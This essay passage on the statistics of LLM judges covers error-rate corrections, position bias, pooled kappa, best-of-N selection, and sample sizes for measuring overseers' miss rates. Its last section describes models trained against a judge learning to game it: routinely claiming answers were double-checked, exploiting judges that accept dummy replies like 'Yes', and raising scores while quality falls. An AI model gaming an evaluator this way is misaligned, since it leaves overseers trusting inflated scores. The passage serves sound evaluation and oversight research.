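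Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can't improve precision at any true rate unless both exceed about 85%. If both are 95%, it improves precision only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

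Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The judge's rates in the parentheses differ only if the sample happens to contain unusually many or few answers of the kind the judge flags. Researchers choose the weight λ to minimize the estimate's variance. When the judge is uninformative, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For binary labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than Rogan and Gladen's. But the method adds little information about rare events. The judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 81% if half the answers were harmful, but by only about 14% if 1%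 were.

The two methods also fail in different ways. Suppose half of the human sample is harmful. The humans and the judge both label 50% of it harmful, so the basic version of prediction-powered inference, with λ = 1, makes no adjustment and leaves the estimate at 5.9%. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 1%, because it uses the sample only to measure the judge's error rates. Those rates must be the same in the sample and the data, but the share of harmful answers can differ.

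That requirement is often not met when researchers compare models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

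The correction could only make the error worse. When both models share the same error rates, the specificity term cancels and the formula divides the raw difference by its denominator, Youden's J. Dividing by a J between 0 and 1 enlarges the difference without changing its sign. The published figures imply that the shared J was Qwen's, about 0.38. Gemma's was only 0.09, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

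Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples got the direction right and put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, although its interval still excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. I would go further and not use a judge with a J of 0.09 for this purpose, since nearly all the information comes from the human labels.

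Measured error rates may also go out of date, because companies can change the model behind a service without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the usual corrections treat a judge's errors as fixed, and proposes regular human checks to find out whether a change in scores comes from the system or the judge. Every correction also moves the estimate towards what the human labellers would have said. Guerdan and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference therefore inherits any distortion that a forced choice introduces into the human labels.

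### Stable verdicts that depend on order

A judge can also give very consistent verdicts that depend partly on the order of the replies. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same pairs of replies and also swapped the order. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdict. But its position bias was 0.192. Position bias measures how far the first reply's share of wins is from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. Ignoring ties, replies in one position won about 69% of the time, although the same replies appeared in both positions.

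The same judge matched human labels on 81.0% of the pairs where the human had a preference, about as often as two humans agreed in Zheng and colleagues' study. If a developer always put a new system's replies in the favoured position, the system could seem to beat an equally good rival by more than two to one, and repeating the test would give the same result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High reliability doesn't cause position bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of position, but the judge then provides little information about pairs where its verdict depends on the order.

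### Good averages and bad decisions

Pooling different kinds of verdict can hide low agreement on the one that matters most. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the earlier study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, a jury of three models checked 64 chatbot replies to messages based on real cases, judging each reply on seven criteria. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 over all seven. Kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 for whether it embellished or encouraged the user's delusion.

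The second criterion covers some of the most dangerous replies. One user believed that hostile forces were hunting them, and a chatbot told them to consider building a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". A company that relied on the pooled 0.74 would put too much trust in the jury on this criterion, where trust is least justified. The 0.34 is a rough figure, because it comes from 64 replies to only 16 messages. The human raters also had no clinical training. Their own kappa of 0.80 was pooled too, so it doesn't show whether they found the same criterion difficult.

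Pooling criteria can even produce a positive kappa when kappa is zero on every criterion. Suppose that 90% of replies meet one criterion and 10% meet another, and that a judge labels replies "yes" at random at those rates. Its kappa is zero on each criterion. If we pool the two, half of all labels are "yes", so expected agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. This pooled kappa is positive only because the judge labels replies "yes" more often on the criterion that is met more often.

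The same thing happens when a judge chooses between answers to one question. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and a judge picks the one to use. Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing by its scores achieved only 21.0% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

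Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got low scores for all four answers and others got high scores for all four, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds. These differences made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Zhu's KR-20 had a similar problem, since it measured a property of the answers and not of the judge.

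Ties made the choice harder. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. On nearly every prompt, GPT-5 gave its highest score to at least two answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the judges Landesberg tested, but it didn't improve the choices, because rescaling doesn't change which answer has the highest score.

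Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. But with four answers and a strict limit on computation, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores. Using a better judge helped more reliably. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

The choice of test answers can hide all this. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. *GAUGE* (2026) found the same pattern when judges ranked whole AI agents. The judges' rankings correlated with measured success rates at 0.84 to 0.94 across all the agents, but at only 0.25 to 0.51 among the top 11, too low to distinguish from chance. The top agents were nearly equal, so the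 measured success rates may also have put them in the wrong order. Still, a developer choosing between two leading agents learns little from a correlation of 0.94 that depends on including weak ones.

### Overseers and rare misses

Average agreement is least useful for assessing overseers, because a single missed case can do more harm than hundreds of false alarms. If humans flag 1% of actions as harmful, an overseer that never flags anything still agrees with them on 99%. A team therefore needs to know what share of harmful actions its overseer misses, and measuring that takes many harmful cases.

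Suppose an overseer catches all 300 harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. In general, zero misses in *n* cases give an upper limit of about 3/*n*. With 50 cases the limit is 6%, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because an overseer that checks a million actions a day, 1% of them harmful, could let through 100 harmful actions every day.

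Harmful cases are also hard to find. If 1% of actions are harmful, humans have to label about 30,000 random actions to find 300. Reviewing only the actions the overseer flagged would take much less work, but it would never reveal a harmful action the overseer missed. If the overseer has 95% sensitivity and specificity, five of every 9,410 unflagged actions are harmful, so reviewers would have to check about 1,900 of them to find one miss.

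An enriched sample, which includes more harmful cases than real use would, reduces the work. Researchers can plant harmful cases, collect them from past incidents or search for them with a separate filter. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from an enriched sample to real use, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful cases and specificity only on harmless ones. Agreement, kappa and the share of flags that are correct generally can't, because they depend on how common harmful cases are.

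Even with enrichment, some misses take many labels to find. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and a simple filter marks 10,000 actions as suspicious, including 900 of the harmful ones. Humans label 3,000 suspicious actions and 3,000 of the rest. They find about 270 harmful actions in the first group and three in the second. Random sampling would take about 27,000 labels to find as many. But each of the three represents about 30 harmful actions that the filter didn't mark, so if the overseer misses one of them, its estimated miss rate rises by three percentage points. The sample therefore contains the least evidence about the least suspicious harmful actions, which an overseer is most likely to miss.

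If the overseer is to replace human reviewers, both should check the same cases. Suppose that humans miss 30 of 300 known violations and the overseer misses 24, including 20 that the humans also miss. The overseer's miss rate is two percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 points worse to 4.4 points better. With separate sets of 300 cases and the same miss rates, the interval would run from 2.6 points worse to 6.6 points better, because one set might have been harder than the other. Shared misses also reduce the number of violations needed to test whether the overseer can replace humans. The earlier test with a five-point margin needed about 450, but about 165 would be enough if the humans and the overseer shared two thirds of their misses.

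The shared misses also matter if the company keeps the reviewers and adds the overseer. Together they would still miss 20 of the 300 violations. If their misses were independent, they would miss only two or three. The same overseer can therefore be a good replacement for a human but add little as a second check, and comparing miss rates alone would not reveal this.

### When the model learns what the judge rewards

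All these figures describe a judge on outputs that were not selected or optimized to score well with it. Selection alone can change the result. Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity checks a model's answers one by one until it accepts one. The accepted answer will be correct 95% of the time if the model is right half the time, but only 16% of the time if the model is right one time in a hundred. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but correct answers are rarer in the second, as with rare faults.

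Landesberg studied only this kind of selection, with a fixed judge and a fixed set of answers. Training also changes the answers. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that claims to have been double-checked, and only 1% of ordinary answers make that claim. A human check of 300 answers would include about three of them, so the flaw would barely lower the judge's agreement with humans. But a model trained to get the judge's approval can learn to make the claim every time. *Judging the Judges* found that some judge models accepted dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure". A model in training could quickly learn to exploit this weakness, which a test on normal answers might never reveal.

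Correcting the judge's acceptance rate with error rates measured on old answers then makes it less accurate. Suppose that humans accepted 68% of a model's answers before training and 70% afterwards, while the judge's rate rose from 66% to 90%. If the judge had 95% sensitivity and specificity before training, Rogan and Gladen's formula would correct the 66% to 68%. Applied to the trained model with the same error rates, it would turn 90% into 94%. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers are the same in both samples, and training against the judge rewards the model for breaking that assumption.

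After a model is trained using an automated judge, researchers need to label fresh answers from the model and measure the judge's error rates again. A second judge that took no part in training can give an earlier warning, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for judges from one company. The correlation between leading judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small judges were right on 66% of pairs.

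Human labels can fail as a check when people share the evaluator's biases. If both prefer a confident tone, training a model on the evaluator's scores will make it sound more confident, and both will rate it higher. Their agreement could then stay the same or even rise while the answers get worse. Someone would have to verify the answers independently to detect the decline.
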